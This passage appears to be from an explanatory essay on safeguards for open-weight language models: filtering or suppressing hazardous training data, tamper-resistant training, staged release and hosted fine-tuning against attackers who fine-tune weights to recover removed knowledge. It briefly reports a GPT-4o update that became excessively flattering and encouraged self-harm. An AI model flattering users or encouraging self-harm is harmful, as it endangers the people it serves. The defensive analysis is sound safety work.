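Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge in language models, then measured how much fine-tuning on PubMed, a database of medical papers, a model needed before it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model does. At one billion parameters, a model with suppression needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning as one with filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduces performance on the text the model is supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

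If the factor of 20 held for larger models and for hazardous biology, the attacker's shortage of data would be much more serious. It may not hold for either, because one billion parameters is small and predicting medical text is only a rough measure of being able to use the information in it. The result is still notable because O'Brien and colleagues had tried to improve on filtering with false documents and failed.

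Other work tries to make filtering more precise. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one in twelve documents from the general text, many of them presumably harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise benign documents and removing whole documents can waste good data.

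Any such filter must first identify the dangerous text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls the difficulty of getting good labels at scale a critical weakness. It describes a way of training the model that steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. Knowledge from dangerous text that nobody labelled tends to end up in the same parameters. In earlier work that the paper cites, such a method still worked when only half of the harmful examples had labels, whereas filtering failed.

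Thinking Machines suspects that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the filter removed from its training data. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* therefore lists better classifiers for hazardous data and safety training that survives fine-tuning among the open problems it will fund. Casper and colleagues also note that a developer may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

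### Deciding how much control to give away

Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards for open-weight models into five groups. Two change the model itself: curating the training data and training the model to resist tampering. The other three are staged release, tests in which the developer attacks its own model before releasing it, and methods for tracing where copies end up and how people use them.

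Staged release matters because developers can't take weights back once they have released them. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

The four arrangements can therefore be used in sequence. Thinking Machines proposes starting with monitored access to a model, then offering hosted fine-tuning, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. With hosted fine-tuning, users can adapt the model almost as freely as if they had downloaded it, while the company can still see what they do and withdraw access.

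Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and just running it takes at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory in compressed form and 2 terabytes in full. Few individuals own such hardware, though they can rent it. A service like Tinker removes that obstacle for honest users and attackers alike, so a safety test there could stop some attacks even on a very large model whose weights are public. Thinking Machines has yet to publish the evidence it would require before moving a model from one stage to the next.
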